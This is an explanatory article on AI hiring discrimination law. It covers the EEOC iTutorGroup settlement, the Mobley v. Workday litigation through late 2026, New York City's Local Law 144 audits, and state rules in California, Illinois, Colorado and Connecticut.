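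The rule the EEOC described needs no AI, only a filter on birth dates, though lawyers often call this the first AI hiring discrimination settlement. The rule was also unusually easy to expose, because it treats every applicant over the age limit alike and a single pair of applications can reveal it. A language model that slightly lowers someone's chances is much harder to catch. Most pairs in Gao and colleagues' audit of GPT-3.5 got matching answers, so an applicant who submitted one pair would probably learn nothing.

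### More than 100 rejections

Derek Mobley's case against Workday is much harder to prove. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and process job applications. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its software since 2017 and been turned down every time. One was at Hewlett Packard, where he was already doing very similar work as a contractor. He applied for a customer service job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m.

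How unlikely Mobley's 100 rejections were depends on how competitive the jobs were. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' figures for 2024, when employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If each of Mobley's applications had independently had that chance, the probability of 100 rejections would have been about 0.04%. If the jobs were more competitive and the chance was one in 100, it would have been 37%. Both calculations treat his applications as independent, but they weren't, since a weakness in his résumé would have counted against him each time.

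The rejection after 55 minutes is better evidence that nobody read the application, but it doesn't show that AI rejected it. The employer may have set a simple rule, such as rejecting anyone who answers "no" to a question about a required licence.

### A software vendor as the employers' agent

Mobley sued the vendor, Workday, rather than the employers, so he first had to show that employment law applied to it. In his first complaint, he called Workday an employment agency. According to the law firm Proskauer, Judge Rita Lin dismissed that complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it, and he added the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent.

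Lin accepted that theory in July 2024. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), she reasoned that federal discrimination laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents. A company can be an agent if employers delegate to it work they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting candidates or choosing whom to interview. This applies whether the company uses people or software to do the work.

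Lin tested the argument with a hypothetical case in which a vendor secretly designs a tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and employers buy it without knowing this. Without agent liability, nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination, because the employers did not intend to discriminate.

Under a limit she set, a company that makes a spreadsheet is not an agent of an employer who uses it to sort applicants by birth date and drop everyone over 40, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. By the same reasoning, a vendor that had merely supplied iTutorGroup with a filter would probably not have been liable, while iTutorGroup would.

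The ruling was a limited victory for applicants. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so Lin decided only that Workday could be liable if they were. She dismissed the claim that Workday had meant to discriminate, because Mobley had alleged no facts to support it. She also dismissed the employment agency claim for good, because he had not shown that Workday finds candidates for employers.

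### What counts as being denied a recommendation

In May 2025 Lin let Mobley invite other people to join his age claim. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers applicants aged 40 or over who applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". To qualify, a person must meet three conditions:

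- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
- The result was not a recommendation to hire.
- The employer received that result, or Workday rejected the applicant automatically.

Workday objected that nobody could belong to this group, because its software does not recommend or screen out anyone. Lin pointed to Candidate Skills Match, a feature that compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". A person labelled "low" could count as having been denied a recommendation. She left the parties to work out whether "fair" or "good" would count too.

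The ruling matters for human review because it does not depend on automatic rejection. Lin wrote that Workday's AI may take part in the decision even if it can't reject anyone by itself. A recruiter's click on "reject" would therefore not end the case if the recruiter had relied on a biased label. The EU's highest court reached a comparable result in the SCHUFA case, but only where the score weighed heavily in the decision. Mobley's claim depends on whether the AI's recommendations disadvantaged older applicants as a group, regardless of how much weight a particular employer gave those recommendations.

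To get a court order stopping the practice, applicants also don't need to prove that they would have got the job. It is enough that they had to compete on unequal terms and intend to apply through Workday again. Compensation may depend on their qualifications.

Preliminary certification has a low threshold, and its only direct effect is that possible members receive notice and may join. Workday had warned that this could involve hundreds of millions of people, because employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period. According to the law firm blog Employment Law Worldview, slightly more than 15,000 people joined by the deadline of 7 March 2026.

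### The rulings of 2026

Workday next argued that the federal age discrimination law protects employees from disparate impact but not applicants. Lin rejected this in March 2026, though she also dismissed some claims under California law and gave the plaintiffs until 27 March to correct them, as HR Dive reports. The order only allowed the age claim to continue, so the employment lawyer Bussing's summary in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, "not much, carry on", is fair, although some coverage treated the order as a turning point. In July Lin refused to let Workday appeal the point early, finding that an appeal would not bring the case closer to its end, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

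On 22 June 2026 Lin ruled that the renewed California claims could proceed because the plaintiffs had now alleged that Workday designs and runs its screening tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday can be directly liable under state law for what it does on an employer's behalf, even if the employer is not liable. Applicants outside California may also be able to rely on its law, so the ruling could affect any vendor based in the state.

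Lin also allowed a claim that the software can screen out people with disabilities through indirect signs of illness. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) gives employment gaps as an example. A recruiter might see such a gap as an ordinary weakness without knowing that illness caused it. Lin dismissed a separate claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

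In another ruling that month, the court held that attorney-client privilege protects the bias-testing data the plaintiffs had requested from Workday, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. This made the case harder to prove. Workday says it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups, but outsiders can't check that claim without the data. The results may be as good as Workday implies, but a defendant's unverified assurance is weak evidence.

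The plaintiffs have also lost federal support. The EEOC supported Mobley earlier in the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). But in April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. The order did not change the law, so private lawsuits and state enforcement now matter more.

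### Who rejected the applicants?

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to let them also sue on behalf of classes of applicants who allege race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Workday replied on 10 November with two filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes. In one, Workday opposes these classes, which it says would include millions of people. In the other, it asks Lin to break up the existing age group, so that its more than 15,000 members would have to sue individually.

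The dispute concerns three features, Candidate Skills Match, Spotlight and Fetch. Spotlight measures how well an application matches a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants whom a recruiter might want to consider. According to Workday, two companies built the three features and trained them on different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. If that is right, it will be harder to show that one practice affected everyone.

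Workday says it is "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge. In ITPro's *'The claims in the suit are false'*, its spokesperson says that customers keep full control of hiring. The plaintiffs say the software screened them out, citing the speed and timing of the rejections. Each account could be true of some employers. One recruiter might read every file and ignore the software's labels, while another might open only the files marked "strong".

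Workday's best argument is that many members of the group may never have encountered its AI. The plaintiffs' declarations cover 112 employers that had switched on at least one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not, so the features could not have caused rejections at roughly four out of five of these employers. Workday also says it has seen no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000 people who joined.

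Workday also points out that applicants reported the same outcome, rejection or silence, from employers with and without the features. This argument is weaker than the previous one because most applicants for most jobs get one of those two outcomes, with or without bias. Individual accounts therefore can't show whether the features made a difference. A useful comparison would need interview rates by age group. Suppose 10% of applicants under 40 and 9% of older applicants got interviews at employers without the features, an impact ratio of 0.9. If the figures at otherwise similar employers with the features were 10% and 6%, the ratio would be 0.6, and the software would be a plausible cause.

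Nobody has published that comparison, and Workday says the data the parties obtained contain no ages. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age and declined to give an opinion on causation. Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years could stand in for age when identifying people to notify. They might also work for this comparison, though people who study later in life would make the estimate less accurate.

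| Question | The applicants' account | Workday's account | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the vendor be liable? | Yes, as the employers' agent | No, it only supplies software | Yes, if the facts are as alleged |
| Did the AI score these applicants? | Yes | No evidence for most of them | Undecided |
| Who rejected them? | The software screened them out | Recruiters and hiring managers | Undecided |
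| Did the AI put protected groups at a disadvantage? | Yes | No, it considers only qualifications | Undecided |
| Did Workday intend to discriminate? | Yes, at first | No | Claim dismissed in 2024 |

Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027. Her decision on whether to break up the age group won't show whether the software was biased. It would still make a large practical difference, because few rejected applicants can afford statistical experts on their own.

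Workday's defence that its customers make the hiring decisions should also worry those customers. If recruiters made every decision, their employers are the obvious defendants. An employer that tells applicants the tool only recommends therefore needs evidence of what its recruiters did. The most useful records would show whether recruiters opened the files marked "low" and how often they invited those applicants anyway.

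### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City instead regulates the tools directly. Since July 2023 it has enforced Local Law 144, which applies to software that issues a score, classification or recommendation to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. It must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

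The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, but the law sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although it would risk a discrimination claim. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability, so it would have missed the rule at iTutorGroup and would not test Mobley's age claim.

Whether the law applies at all depends on how the employer uses the output. Under the city's rules, a tool substantially assists or replaces discretion in only three situations:

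- The employer relies solely on its output.
- The employer gives that output more weight than any other criterion.
- The employer uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person.

Adding a nominal reviewer can take a tool outside all three. Suppose an employer ranks applicants by the average of three marks out of 100, one from the AI and two from a recruiter who looks briefly at experience and qualifications. The AI's mark counts for a third, no more than either of the others, and isn't used to overrule anyone, so the employer can conclude that it needs no audit and no notice.

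But even when criteria have equal weight, their influence depends on how widely the marks vary. If the recruiter gives almost everyone between 65 and 75 on both criteria, the recruiter's marks can move an applicant's average by less than seven points. If the AI's marks run from 10 to 95, they can move it by 28. The AI then determines most of the ranking, though it looks like a minor factor in the official formula. Avery and colleagues found that recruiters do tend to bunch their marks, so the example is plausible.

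Employers judge for themselves whether their tools are covered, and hardly any have published audit reports or notices. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had student investigators search 391 employers' websites as a jobseeker might, and the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Some of the other employers may not use such tools, and others may have decided that a recruiter's involvement exempts them, so the missing documents don't prove that they broke the law. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, a problem the researchers call "null compliance".

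The regulator has struggled as well. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, puts the maximum penalty at $1,500 per violation per day, but this is little deterrent if violations go unnoticed. In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a critical review of the city's enforcement. The city had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Few applicants know about these tools, so waiting for complaints is a poor way to police them. The city had received only two complaints in two years, and three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to its helpline never reached the right department.

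### What four states require

State rules differ mainly in whether they ban discriminatory results, require notice, or give people a way to reach a human. The table also includes New York City. "Human review" here means a duty to have a person consider the case.

| Place | Status in December 2026 | Human review | Notice | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, civil rights rules | In force since October 2025 | No | No | No |
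| California, privacy rules | Duties start on 1 January 2027 | No, but it can exempt a tool | Before use | One way to avoid offering an opt-out |
| Illinois | In force since January 2026 | No | Yes | No |
| Colorado | Starts on 1 January 2027 | On request after an adverse decision, within limits | Yes | Yes, through that review |
| Connecticut | Ban on AI as a defence since October 2026 | No | From October 2027 | No |
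| New York City | Enforced since July 2023 | No | Ten business days before use | No |

California has two sets of rules. The civil rights rules confirm that discrimination law covers automated tools and require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. A court can also consider whether an employer tested its tool for bias, which gives employers a reason to test and keep the results.

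California's privacy rules, which apply mostly to larger businesses, cover tools that replace or substantially replace human decisions. They contain the clearest American definition of human involvement. A tool falls outside the rules if the person using it knows how to interpret its output, analyses that output along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The recruiter who glances at a file and approves the AI's ranking would not meet this definition, though the same review might be enough to avoid New York's law. Neither California's definition nor the EU's AI Act specifies how much time the person must spend on the review.

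Employers must give notice before using a covered tool, explain their use of it on request and usually let people opt out. They need not offer an opt-out if people can appeal to a person with the power to reverse the decision. Hiring tools that only assess someone's ability to do the job are also exempt from the opt-out requirement, provided they work as intended and do not discriminate unlawfully. Employers will probably claim this exception for many screening tools, and applicants will find it hard to check whether the tools qualify.

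Illinois made it a civil rights violation to use AI that has a discriminatory effect in decisions such as hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal. Employers must tell people when they use AI for these purposes, but those people have no right to an explanation or a human decision. An older Illinois law requires employers to get applicants' consent before using AI to analyse recorded video interviews. Employers that rely solely on this analysis to choose whom to meet in person must report the race and ethnicity of applicants who do and don't advance, so here too, involving a human reviewer removes a duty.

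Connecticut's Senate Bill 5 bars employers from citing their use of AI as a defence against discrimination claims. Mills calls this the strictest employer-liability provision in any state. It may change less than that suggests, because Lin had already found nothing in federal law that treats a decision differently when software makes it, so the provision mainly saves applicants from having to argue the point in court.

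Colorado comes closest to guaranteeing that a person will review an adverse decision. Its first AI law, passed in 2024, never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May with a narrower law covering tools that materially influence decisions such as hiring. From January 2027, an employer must give notice that it uses such a tool and explain an adverse decision within 30 days. The applicant can correct wrong data and ask for a person to reconsider the decision, but the employer has to provide this review only as far as is commercially reasonable.

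That limit need not excuse many employers. If a tool rejects 260 of 350 applicants and one in ten asks for a review, someone has to read 26 files, which takes less than two hours at four minutes each. The other 234 applicants get no review, and some of them may have had good grounds for one but assumed the tool was right.
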